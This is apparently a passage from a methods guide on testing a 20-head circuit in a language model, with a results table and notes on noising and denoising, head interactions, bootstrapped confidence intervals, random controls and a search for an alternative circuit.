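| Clean and corrupted prompts without patching | 2 | Logit differences of 3.5 and 0 |
| Noising each of the 20 heads, then all together | 21 | Single losses sum to 1.2; joint loss 2.9; excess +1.7 (1.5 to 1.9) |
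| Denoising each of the 20 heads, then all together | 21 | Single gains sum to 3.6; joint gain 2.4 |
| Noising the other 124 heads together | 1 | Loss 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5); faithfulness 89% |
| Repeating the noising tests with mean ablation | 22 | Excess +1.4; faithfulness 93% |
| Noising every pair within the circuit | 190 | 14 significant pairs; all 190 excesses sum to +1.1 |
| Noising 100 random subsets of 5 circuit heads and 100 of 10 | 200 | Single losses underestimate the joint loss by 0.06 and 0.3 on average |
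| Testing 100 random sets of 20 other heads | 324 | Largest joint loss 0.9; largest excess +0.3; highest faithfulness 22% |
| Searching for a disjoint alternative | 625 | The best set keeps 35% of the logit difference |

The joint effect of the 20 heads is more than twice the sum of their single losses. Pairwise interactions account for +1.1 of the +1.7 excess, so the other +0.6 must come from interactions among three or more heads. Denoising also indicates that the heads partly substitute for each other, since restoring all of them gains less than the sum of the single gains.

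Confidence intervals need no extra model runs. The researcher can store the result for each prompt and compute the intervals by bootstrapping over prompts, or over whole templates if many prompts share a template. If the researcher chose the circuit by ranking attention heads by their individual effects, bootstrapping the effects stored during that search also shows how often each head ranks in the top 20.

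The researcher reports testing 190 of the model's 10,296 pairs of heads. The Bonferroni threshold for 190 tests is 3.65 standard errors. With the noise assumed in the earlier power calculations, 1,000 prompts give 80% power only for an excess of about 0.14 logits or more. The researcher did not individually test any of the 2,480 pairs with one head in the circuit and one outside it.

**Random control.** Each random set takes two runs, one that noises the set and one that noises everything else. Calculating the excess also requires the single losses of the 124 other heads. Ideally, each set has as many heads in each layer as the circuit. The report should include where the random heads were drawn from, because the Python circuit in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* beat random circuits drawn from outside it, but not those drawn from the whole model.

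To search for an alternative circuit that shares no heads with the first, the researcher ablates the first circuit, then tries ablating each of the other 124 heads in random order, leaving a head ablated if the score doesn't fall. Five random orders take 620 runs, and testing the five resulting sets on new prompts takes five more. This search can miss a good alternative, so the report gives the method and the best result rather than saying that no alternative exists.

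All this takes 1,406 runs, about 13% of the number needed to measure every pair of heads in the model. The runs would take less than six hours on one GPU, even at the speed assumed earlier for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that a report also state the scope of its claim and the alternatives that remain. Here, the researcher can claim that on prompts like these, the 20 heads are jointly important, partly back each other up, and do most of the task without the other heads. They can't claim to have found every backup, or that the circuit would behave the same way in a heavily damaged model.
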